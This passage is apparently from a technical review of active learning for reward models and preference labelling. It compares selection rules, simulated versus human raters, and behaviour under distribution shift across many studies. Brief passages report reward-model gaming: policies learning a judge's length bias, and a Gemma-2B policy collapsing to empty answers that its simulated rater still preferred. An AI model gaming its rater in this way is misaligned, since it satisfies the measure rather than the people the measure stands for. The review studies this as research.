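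The same judge also supplied the labels and scored the results. If it overrates long answers, a reward model that learns to do the same will score higher. D-optimal design did less well in Zhao and Jun's replay of human labels from the Anthropic data, where it led early but then fell behind their greedy rule. They also used a simpler predictor, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

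### Synthetic labels and crowd labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same methods with synthetic and human labels. The items were short clips of simulated robots and a ball moving through a maze. In the main experiments, each predictor started with eight labels and then received 60 more for pairs drawn from a pool of 150,000. A formula produced the labels from the clips' true rewards, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the labels were wrong.

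The researchers compared five ways of representing uncertainty, testing each with labels chosen at random and with labels chosen by mutual information. The table shows how much choosing by mutual information raised the average log-probability of the correct label over a run. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gain at least this large if the way labels were chosen made no difference.

| How the predictor represents uncertainty | Gain from selection | p-value |
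|---|---|---|
| Committee of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Many sampled versions of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve over 200 combinations of weights (the study's own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing which comparisons to label, rather than picking them at random, clearly helped three of the five methods. It barely helped the study's own method, but that method still predicted better than the committee. Its lead was 0.05 when both used chosen labels, and 0.04 when it used random labels and the committee used chosen ones. So switching to the better predictor helped more than choosing the committee's labels well.

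The selection rule also mattered. When the researchers chose labels by disagreement or total uncertainty instead of mutual information, the two strongest predictors did no better than with randomly chosen labels.

In the test with crowd labels, which used the same 12 tasks, selection helped none of the five methods. The researchers suspect that the crowd workers had different preferences, while their method assumes a single annotator with one set of preferences. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately from other differences. People may also misjudge a short clip or stop paying attention. Random mistakes at the rate found in the synthetic labels can't fully explain the result, because selection still helped three methods with those labels.

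An older study of similar tasks somewhat supports the idea that a shared goal matters, though it had too few participants to settle the question. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked six people to teach a simulated agent to reach a particular place in a maze. Each person first compared 100 random pairs of clips, and the program then chose from those answers. Committee disagreement gave the best result of the methods they tried. The participants all had the same goal, so they had less reason to disagree than a crowd would.

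Shin and colleagues also ran 16 tasks three times each with error-free synthetic labels, and trained a policy on every reward model. Labels chosen by committee disagreement led to a better policy than random labels in 14 of the 16 tasks. Using dropout to measure disagreement instead led to a worse policy than random labels in 11 tasks.

The 14 wins are weaker evidence than they look. Shin and colleagues had found that, on many of these tasks, setting every reward to zero produced a policy about as good as one trained on the true rewards, because the recorded behaviour was already good enough to imitate. They identified five tasks in which the reward clearly mattered, and committee disagreement beat random choice in four of them.

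### Sharing the labels between people and an AI judge

All these rules decide which comparisons get a label at all. A developer can also have a language model label everything cheaply and send people only the comparisons that it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method of this kind:

1. A language model labels every pair, following the user's principles and a few examples.
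2. A reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the program subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the one that the language model preferred.
3. The program sorts the pairs by this gap. It accepts the labels with large positive gaps, where the reward model strongly agrees with them. It reverses the labels with large negative gaps without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs from the range just above the reversed ones, where mistakes are likely but the program cannot tell which labels are wrong.
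5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the accepted ones, and the process repeats.

The program finds the limit for accepting labels from a sharp bend in the sorted curve, and uses the negative of that limit for reversing them. For example, if it accepts labels with gaps above 3, it reverses those with gaps below −3.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, treating the recorded human labels as the truth. When people labelled 6 to 7 per cent of the pairs, the final labels were about as accurate as if people had labelled them all. Models trained with DPO on these labels did better than models trained on the full set of human labels.

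The 6 to 7 per cent figure compares the method with labelling every pair by hand. Measuring the benefit of choosing the pairs would require a comparison with sending people a random 6 to 7 per cent. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 80 per cent right. If people relabel 700 random pairs, they correct about 140 mistakes and accuracy rises to 81.4 per cent. If the program instead chooses 700 pairs of which half are mislabelled, accuracy rises to 83.5 per cent.

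Even if all 700 labels were wrong, correcting them would raise the accuracy to only 87 per cent. In a case like this, most of the improvement must come from the labels that the program reverses by itself and from what the reward model learns from the corrections. The saving therefore comes from the whole system, and the choice of pairs is only one part of it.

The method has an advantage over rules that start without labels. Every pair already has a label, which may contradict the committee's prediction when the committee is confidently wrong, and this marks the pair as suspicious. With an unlabelled pair, there would be no sign of the error.

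This works only when the reward model and the language model make different mistakes, but the reward model learned from the language model's labels. If the language model nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will probably learn to do the same. The wrong labels will then have large positive gaps, and the program will accept them.

Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the accepted labels at the start, less than 0.1 per cent of the data. For 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten checks. If a tenth of the accepted labels were wrong, even ten random checks would find no mistakes about 35 per cent of the time. The check should reveal a language model that misinterprets the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects only some of the pairs.

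Treating the recorded labels as the truth is also a problem because each label usually reflects one person's choice. If two raters agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of such pairs, some of the language model's supposed mistakes will be answers that other raters would have given. This could partly explain why models trained on the mixed labels did better than models trained on human labels alone, although Xu and colleagues credit their method of selecting the data.

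### Few tests outside the pool

Most of these experiments tested reward models on items from the same source as the pool. Shen and colleagues used new prompts and answers, but they took the prompts from the same datasets and generated the answers with the same language models. The robot studies took their training and test comparisons from the same collections of recorded behaviour.

Gleave and Irving, and Melo and colleagues, went further by testing on summaries of news articles, but both used the same 2,284 comparisons. A set of that size measures accuracy only to within about 2 percentage points, so a small gain or loss could go unnoticed. The change from Reddit posts to news is also a natural shift. The summaries existed before the researchers trained their reward models, so none came from a policy that had learned to score well on those models.

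## Experiments in which a model produces new outputs and a simulated rater judges them

A replay can test a selection rule only on outputs that somebody has already judged. To see how a rule performs while the policy is changing, researchers need to generate new outputs from it during the experiment and get a judgement on each new pair. A run with 200,000 comparisons at a minute each would take one person more than 3,000 hours, and testing a rule properly takes several runs. Most researchers therefore use a simulated rater.

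### When to collect the labels

In their 2017 experiments with video clips, Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, then showed the rater those on which the predictions varied most. To test which parts of the method mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

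In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Collecting all the labels at the start did much worse than collecting them throughout training. A predictor trained only on early clips learned just part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that those clips did not cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

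Random selection can also be done online, with new labels collected for the current policy's outputs throughout training. A study that compares an online selection method with offline random selection therefore changes both when the labels are collected and how the outputs are chosen.

Christiano and colleagues also doubted that reducing the number of labels further was worthwhile, because training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Labels for language models can cost far more, since reading two long answers takes longer than the three to five seconds raters spent on a pair of clips.

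### Early tests with language models

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small language model write 100 answers to each prompt, and each selection rule picked two of them to compare. A reward model built on a larger language model acted as the rater. Double Thompson sampling, which compares two answers that each have some chance of being the best, needed far fewer labels than random pairs to reach high performance. It also did better than choosing the pair with the highest variance. They suggest that the variance rule can waste labels on answers already confidently predicted to be poor. They measured performance by having the trained predictor pick the best of 100 new answers, without changing the language model itself.

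The policy did change in the experiments in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). Policies with about 800 million parameters generated pairs of film reviews or summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 chose between them. The rule selected pairs with a large gap in DPO's implicit reward. A large gap is a confident prediction of which text GPT-4 will choose, and DPO makes a large correction when that prediction is wrong. The rule found many confident mistakes of the kind that committee rules miss.

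With 256 labels, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's film reviews to the original model's 82 per cent of the time when the method chose which outputs to label, and 76 per cent when they were chosen at random. With 768 labels, the gap narrowed to 90 against 88 per cent. On the summaries, the method's advantage grew from 1 percentage point at 256 labels to 4 points at 512. These are averages over nine runs. At 128 labels, selection made no clear difference, which makes sense because the starting model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences.

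### Ten times fewer labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger saving in labels. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on a wide range of prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, this model (the policy) generated sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs. A committee of 100 small networks, or heads, predicted the rater's choice for every pair, and the program requested a label for the pair whose predictions had the greatest variance. After every 64 labels, it updated the reward model and the policy.

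In one example, the task is to identify the sentiment of a passage about the water in foods such as lettuce. The committee disagreed most about the answers "positive" and "Neutral", and least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a rater's choice would reveal almost nothing.

The simulated rater was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose each answer with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the one with the lower score. The same rater then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. By this measure, the active method with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000.

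Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This figure comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate, the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's answer:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The experiment used only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels.

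This projection is very sensitive to b. The tenfold saving measured at 20,000 labels and the 1,000-fold saving forecast at one million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the tenfold saving would grow to about 230-fold at one million labels. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

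### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold saving also compares two methods that differ in more than selection. The offline run used random pairs of answers from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues ran two other versions, which help to separate the causes:

- The periodic version collected labels in blocks of 25,600. After each block it retrained the reward model and the policy, then used the new policy to write the next answers. It chose pairs at random and otherwise trained much as the offline version did, so its advantage over the offline version comes mainly from fresher outputs.
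- The online version updated both models after every 64 labels, but asked about two of the sixteen answers at random. Comparing it with the full method shows what selecting pairs by disagreement adds.

Both versions did much better than offline training, and selection improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains. However, they present these comparisons only as curves and do not state how many labels selection alone saves. The tenfold figure is therefore an upper limit on selection's contribution, which could be much smaller.

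Even the step from offline to online involved other changes. In the basic method, an update strengthens or weakens an answer in proportion to p − 0.5, where p is the predicted chance that it beats the other answer. If p is 0.7, the favoured answer gets a signal of 0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Models trained with earlier online methods of this type improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the two signals would be 0.25 and −0.15.

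The online versions also got more training out of each label. Besides the labelled pair, the policy trained on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest among the sixteen. After each batch, it also trained on similar pairs for 64 further prompts without any new labels. The offline policy trained only on random pairs. Part of the advantage over offline training may therefore come from better use of the reward model rather than better labels.

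### A pool written by thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection with random choice more directly, because every rule chose from the same answers. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts, and a rule picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt. As the rater, a large Qwen model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The answer with the higher average score was treated as the preferred one.

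They then trained a new reward model on each rule's labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Separately, they trained a policy on the same labels with DPO and averaged its results on four downstream tests, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general preference. The table gives the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the downstream tests.

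| How the pair was chosen | RewardBench 2 | Downstream tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Greatest joint uncertainty | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, with no labels | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 or 0.008 on the downstream tests. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair did no better than random choice for the reward model and did worse for the policy. DeltaUCB, which looks for a large gap in quality, beat random choice on both.

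Double Thompson sampling did well in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues but badly here. It compared good answers with other good answers, and on the rater's scale its winners averaged 4.86 and its losers 4.58. DeltaUCB's winners averaged 4.71 and its losers 2.11, which gives DPO a much clearer example of what to avoid. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either of the two large-gap rules led to a better policy than 60,000 random pairs.

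The last row of the table shows that this gain may have little to do with learning a rater's preferences. The method in that row always pairs an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters with one from a model with 32 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It requires no judgements, yet it produced the best policy, though also by far the worst reward model. Labels were therefore valuable for training a reward model, but pairs with a reliable gap in quality were enough for DPO.

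### How stable the gains are

With DPO, much of DeltaUCB's lead over random choice comes from one of the four downstream tests, AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, the average gain is 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random choice, so the lead falls from 0.074 to 0.031.

DeltaUCB's lead over random choice also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the downstream tests with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. With IPO, random choice gained 0.123 and DeltaUCB gained 0.126. With SimPO, the gains were 0.166 and 0.175. Both differences are smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs. The large-gap rules reached their best results with fewer labels, but a developer who could label the whole set would have gained little from DeltaUCB.

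For the reward model, the headline gain of 0.339 may be too high. When Melikidze and colleagues ran DeltaUCB five times with different random seeds, the average gain was 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random choice. These runs may have used different settings from the headline result, since the researchers tuned each active rule separately for DPO and for reward modelling. They chose among up to 12 combinations of settings by benchmark results, whereas random choice had no settings to tune. Given the variation between the five runs, the best of 12 equally good combinations would score about 0.02 above their average by luck.

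Luck of that size does not explain the whole difference between 0.282 and 0.339. DeltaUCB also beat random choice on three other sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.039. It therefore probably helps the reward model, but by less than the first result suggests.

The candidate pool mattered more than either of these details. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.112 on the downstream tests with all 30 models in the pool, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. A rule that selects for large gaps in quality needs a pool that contains them, and several answers to the same prompt from a single policy may not contain them.

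A varied pool also takes a lot of computing time to produce. Generating all the answers took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection loop took another 32. Random choice needs only two answers per prompt, which would take roughly 40 GPU-hours. The extra 590 hours could still be worthwhile if they replaced tens of thousands of human judgements. A developer who needs fewer labelled pairs can also generate answers for fewer prompts, which would reduce the computing time.

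### Random choice from the policy's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* studies the case where the current policy generates every answer in the pool. The researchers adapted Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. They trained four policies, with up to seven billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The simulated raters included three open reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

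The experiments covered 27 combinations of policy, prompts and rater, usually with three runs of each method. Selection had the higher average win rate in 10 combinations and random choice in 17. Random choice had the higher average in all six combinations with GPT-5 as the rater. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on general instructions, its win rate was 55 per cent with random pairs and 49 per cent with selected ones.

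A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took without. Selection did not consistently reduce the amount of labelling needed in these experiments. If it had, the extra three minutes per cycle would matter little when people needed an hour to label each batch.

The researchers found one possible benefit of selection, which is that it helps a model keep its general ability. They measured this ability with seven standard benchmarks, and some policies lost much of it while winning many comparisons. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness, random choice lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with one rater and 12.4 with another, while selection hardly changed it with either.

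Very few collapses account for these averages. The spread of the first result suggests that one of the three runs lost about 30 points while the other two lost almost nothing. Selection failed similarly when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions, losing 9.4 points on average while random choice gained 1.1. Random choice lost more than nine points on average in six of the 27 combinations, and selection did so in three. Selection may make collapse less likely, but a few more runs could easily change that impression.

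### Why the three studies disagree

The studies from 2026 differ in almost every part of the experiment:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the main result | Offline, random pairs | Random pairs from the same pool | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Candidate answers | 16 from the current policy | 30 from 30 different models | Several from the current policy |
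| Guide to selection | Disagreement among 100 heads | Score ranges from 20 heads | The policy's entropy, then the reward gap |
| What the rule selects | A pair for every prompt | A pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| Main measure | Win rate | Benchmarks | Win rate and benchmarks |

Some of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. The tenfold saving includes the benefit of online collection, which random choice also had in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. That study therefore contradicts only the claim that selection adds a large further benefit, for which Asghari and colleagues give no separate number. Its results are compatible with the finding that online training beats offline training.

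The pools of answers explain another part of the difference in results. Melikidze and colleagues' large-gap rules could pair a strong answer from a large model with a weak one from a small model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, both answers came from the same policy, so the gaps were probably smaller and less reliable. The paper suggests that answers from a well-pretrained policy are already so informative that a random pair teaches it nearly as much as a selected one, but it did not test this explanation directly and tried only one selection rule.

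That rule also did not use a committee. It relied on the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the answers to a prompt are, not how uncertain anyone is about which answer raters prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because it has many possible answers, even if the reward model can judge poems well. Length may also distort the measure, because Muldrew and colleagues added up the terms for all the words or word fragments in an answer. A prompt that calls for long answers therefore tends to score higher than one that calls for a single sentence.

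Choosing prompts as well as pairs of answers can make the training set less varied. For example, a rule that keeps only the prompts with the highest entropy may drop most of the short factual questions. Asghari and colleagues, and Melikidze and colleagues, avoided this by asking for one label on every prompt and using their rules only to choose which two answers to compare.

The committees also differed. Asghari and colleagues kept updating the network beneath the heads as labels arrived, so the heads worked with features that adapted to the rater. Melikidze and colleagues froze that network, but they took it from a reward model already trained on preferences, so their program could predict well from the start which answers were better. A project in a specialised field might have no such model, and its first selections could be much worse.

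Choosing uncertain pairs helped the policy in one study and hurt it in another. This is the hardest part of the disagreement to explain, but the role of the labels may account for it. With DPO, a labelled pair provides information about what the rater prefers and also serves as an example from which the policy learns. An uncertain pair may be informative about the rater's preferences but a poor training example, since its two answers are often similar in quality.

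Asghari and colleagues' method chooses the pairs to label separately from the pairs that train the policy. Labels on uncertain pairs improve the reward model, which then picks the best and worst of the sixteen answers for the policy to learn from, so the policy gets clear examples that nobody had to label. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the training method, but it fits both results.

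DeltaUCB favours pairs with large gaps in quality, whereas *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties. These findings may be compatible, since near-ties may teach a predictor more, while large gaps make better examples for DPO. Yet DeltaUCB also improved the reward model on RewardBench 2, so large gaps can help a predictor too. Its pairs contain more varied mistakes than pairs of strong answers do, which may be useful on a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell correct answers from flawed ones.

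Finally, the studies measure different abilities. Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward model had to find the best of 100 answers, so comparisons between good answers were valuable. A win rate depends on what one rater likes about ordinary answers. A mathematics benchmark checks whether the policy can still solve problems, an ability that the rater's preferences may barely affect. When GPT-5 mini rated answers to the harmlessness prompts in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random choice gave all three policies higher win rates, but selection gave them better benchmark scores.

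### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated raters make these comparisons affordable and let researchers test every rule with the same judge. They also make the labels unusually consistent. Muldrew and colleagues had two models judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60 per cent, so they used GPT-4. Human raters often disagree with one another about summaries like these. Selection might look better with a consistent judge than with people, because fewer of the selected labels are noise.

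Adding random errors only partly solves this. The simulated rater in Asghari and colleagues' study makes errors, but its errors follow the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model uses to interpret the labels. All of its choices also come from a single scale of values, so the experiment cannot reveal problems that arise when raters want different things.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated several raters with conflicting values in robot simulations and other control tasks. One rater might care more about speed and another about saving energy. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each rater. They chose pairs at random and found that selecting by entropy added only a modest gain. But they specified how each rater weighed the goals, whereas with real people a developer has to discover what the conflicting values are, and may not know which judgements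 reflect a conflict and which are mistakes.

Asghari and colleagues, Muldrew and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues each used one model both to supply the labels and to measure the result, so learning that model's biases could raise the score. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to apply to people because their rater is much larger than the policy and behaves in more complex ways. Using such a rater helps guard against rules that work only for a simple one, but the labels and the measurement still share its biases.

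A simulated rater can also misjudge the unusual answers that a policy learns to write. In one harmlessness run in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty answers, which the simulated rater preferred to the original model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time. A person would probably have noticed that something was wrong, but in a simulation the rater's judgements are treated as correct unless the researchers also use an independent test.

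Melikidze and colleagues used other tests, but the labels still came from a model, which agreed with people on 62.7 per cent of the comparisons in AlpacaEval 2. Choosing a better simulated rater is not simple, because a higher benchmark score does not always mean more useful labels. In their early experiments, labels from a specialised reward model led to considerably worse policies than labels from the rater they chose, even though the reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 (0.839 compared with 0.744).

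Simulations also leave out the effort of judging. A simulated rater can score two long answers as easily as two short ones, and it never skips a pair. Christiano and colleagues let people call a pair of clips a tie or say they could not compare them, and the program discarded the pairs they could not compare. If a selection rule chooses unusual or evenly matched answers, people may skip more pairs or take longer over each one, which would reduce the working time saved.

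The same experiments provide the direct evidence on how people compare with simulated raters. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. People did better in one robot task, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. But each result with human labels came from a single run, and all of those runs used selection, so they show that the whole method could work with people, but not that selection beats random choice when people provide the labels.

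Christiano and colleagues suspected that the timing of human work caused some of the difference. Contractors labelled at uneven rates, so too many labels could come from one stage of the policy's training. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. Uneven timing would be a bigger problem for a method that updates after every 64 labels. Collecting 20,000 labels that way takes 313 rounds, each of which has to wait for the slowest rater. With offline collection, a developer can send out all 20,000 pairs at once, so a project that updates in rounds might take longer to finish even if it needs far fewer labels.

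## Tests on items unlike the labelled pool

Most of these experiments tested a predictor on the same kind of item that raters had labelled. Once a predictor is in use, its inputs can also shift naturally to include unfamiliar items.

Whether selection helps depends on what the unlabelled pool contains. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on everyday questions, and users start asking for medical advice. If 50 of the 10,000 pairs in the pool concern medicine, labelling 200 pairs at random would cover about one of them. A rule that picks unfamiliar pairs could select all 50, but no rule can find medical pairs if the pool has none.

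### A few informative items in the pool

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether uncertainty sampling finds items unlike those already labelled when such items are rare. In their example, a classifier is trained on red squares and blue circles, which do not show whether the task is to sort by colour or by shape. The right answer for a blue square is therefore undefined. Labelling a few blue squares would show which task is intended.

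One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains the same ambiguity. It shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95 per cent of the birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by using only the background. In the test set, only half do. A hundred random labels would include about five mismatched birds, but uncertainty sampling picked them far more often. It needed a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random sampling. With equal numbers of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate than random sampling, mainly because its accuracy on mismatched birds was 25 points higher.

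Uncertainty sampling helped less on the other datasets. Random choice needed 1.8 times as many labels to identify animals in photographs from new wildlife cameras, and 1.3 times as many to predict the star ratings of reviews by new reviewers. When Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched birds more common in the training data, the benefit of selection shrank, which fits the earlier evidence that selection helps most when the useful items are rare.

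Selection helped only pretrained networks in these experiments. The others did no better than with random labels, or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already represents the bird and the background as separate features, which makes unusual combinations easier to pick out. *Plex* (2022) also found that large pretrained image models almost always did better with margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, than with random labels. But when models pretrained on everyday photographs were applied to tissue samples or satellite images, selection did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

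If a reward model had learned to score outputs only by length, uncertainty sampling would still miss the exceptions, because the model would be as confident about them as the committee was about pair C.

### A starting set of the wrong kind

Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, measured the effect of shift more directly by running each experiment in two versions, using seven image datasets and repeating every run ten times. In the ordinary version, the starting set, pool and test set all came from the same source. In the shifted version, the starting set differed from the other two. It consisted of the darkest images for four datasets, and for the other three the researchers used divisions already present in the data. The pool still matched the test set, so even random choice supplied labels for the kind of image in the test set.

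The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule gained over random choice, averaged over the whole labelling process. Entropy is uncertainty sampling with a single network, and BALD is the mutual information rule, computed here with dropout instead of a committee.

| Dataset | Entropy, no shift | Entropy, shift | BALD, no shift | BALD, shift | MELL, no shift | MELL, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
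| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.1 | −7.9 | 0.9 | −5.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 3.5 | −3.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
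| FMoW (satellite images) | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The shift made little difference on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on MNIST it turned a gain of about one point into a large loss for both entropy and BALD. MNIST is the only dataset for which both versions used the same number of labels. On the others, the shifted version started with 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 and added fewer in each round, so the shift may not be the only cause of differences between the two versions.

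MELL, the researchers' own rule, adds up how much information a candidate's label would provide about the label of each item in a set of unlabelled target items, which are of the kind the predictor will face. In the earlier example, four committee members predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for pair B, and BALD gives it 0.531 bits. If each member makes the same prediction for a target item as for B, B's label provides 0.32 bits about that item's label. If they instead predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the target item, B's label provides no information about it, because the members who agree about B disagree about the target.

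On the shifted wildlife photographs, this rule kept its advantage, while BALD lost nearly all of its advantage. On MNIST, this rule did about as well as random choice. BADGE, a slower rule that selects items that are both uncertain and varied, beat random choice by 1.4 points on the shifted MNIST data, but it did not finish within 14 days in five of the 14 experiments.

MELL needs examples of the target items but not their labels, and each round used only 100 examples. When users' requests change, a developer can use recent requests as examples. But if the policy is changing, the developer has no examples of what it will write next.

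### The same kinds of item in new proportions

A shift can also change only how common each kind of item is. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training a bird classifier for New York on images from Google. Snowy owls look the same in both, but may be much more common in one.

Importance weighting can correct for this too. Each item's weight is its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the pool. If snowy owls make up 1 per cent of the pool and 20 per cent of the target, each owl has a weight of 20. To avoid such large weights, Zhao and colleagues' method, MALLS, first uses the classifier's guesses to pick equal numbers from each class. With only two classes, owls and other birds, the weights are then 0.4 for owls and 1.6 for the rest. This adds a new source of error, because some of the guesses are wrong.

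In image experiments, common selection rules needed up to 60 per cent fewer labels with this correction. Without it, the benefit of active learning fell as the shift grew, and active learning sometimes did no better than random choice. The correction requires every class in the target to appear in the pool.

This kind of shift hardly arises in preference comparisons, where the two possible answers are about equally common whatever the topic. MALLS would be more useful for a predictor that sorts outputs into categories, such as kinds of harmful answer.

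### A pool in which everything is new

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be*, tested whether uncertainty is still a good way to choose what to label when the whole pool is unfamiliar. They trained models to predict properties of chemical compounds, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine or, in a separate experiment, iron. The models then chose what to label from a pool containing only the excluded compounds. The labels came from physical calculations, so inconsistent raters cannot explain the results.

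Leaving iron compounds out of a network's training data did little harm. Its average error in predicting formation energy was 0.037 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 0.064 on those with iron. When fluorine compounds were left out instead, the error was thirty times higher on those compounds (1.09) than on familiar ones (0.036).

They then selected the compounds with the highest uncertainty, measured, for example, by how much five networks disagreed. With fluorine, random choice did as well or better until the training set included about a fifth of the pool. With iron, selecting by disagreement did slightly better than random choice, but the difference was within the margin of error. Random choice also matched or beat selecting by uncertainty for two types of model based on decision trees.

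Dale and colleagues tried calibrating the uncertainty estimates to match the size of the actual errors on familiar compounds. One method multiplied every estimate by a constant, which cannot improve selection because the compounds stay in the same order. The other used a neural network that could change the order, but it had learned from errors on familiar compounds and did not reliably help with new ones.

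These results seem to conflict with those of Tamkin and colleagues, but the pools were very different. Only one bird in 20 was on the wrong background, so a rule could gain a lot by finding them. Every compound in Dale and colleagues' pool contained the missing element, so even a randomly chosen label supplied something new. This suggests that uncertainty is better at separating unfamiliar items from familiar ones than at ranking the unfamiliar ones. The wildlife photographs partly fit this explanation. All of them were of the target kind, but most contained no animal, which left rare species for a rule to find.

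### Reward models that pass on uncertain pairs

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's uncertainty identifies the comparisons it is likely to get wrong on unfamiliar data. A similar idea was used earlier to divide labelling between people and a language model. In this paper, a small reward model handles most comparisons and passes the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers.

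This reward model reads both answers together instead of scoring each one separately. It had learned from only 6,766 comparisons. The program then measures how unfamiliar the pair is. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is

u = √(1 + φᵀM⁻¹φ)

φ is a list of features computed from the model's last layer. M is the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training pairs, with a constant added along its diagonal. D-optimal design uses the same kind of information matrix. Suppose the constant is 1 and φ has length 1. If 400 training pairs have exactly the same features as the new pair and a predicted probability p of 0.5, u is 1.005. If the features of every training pair are orthogonal to those of the new pair, u is 1.41.

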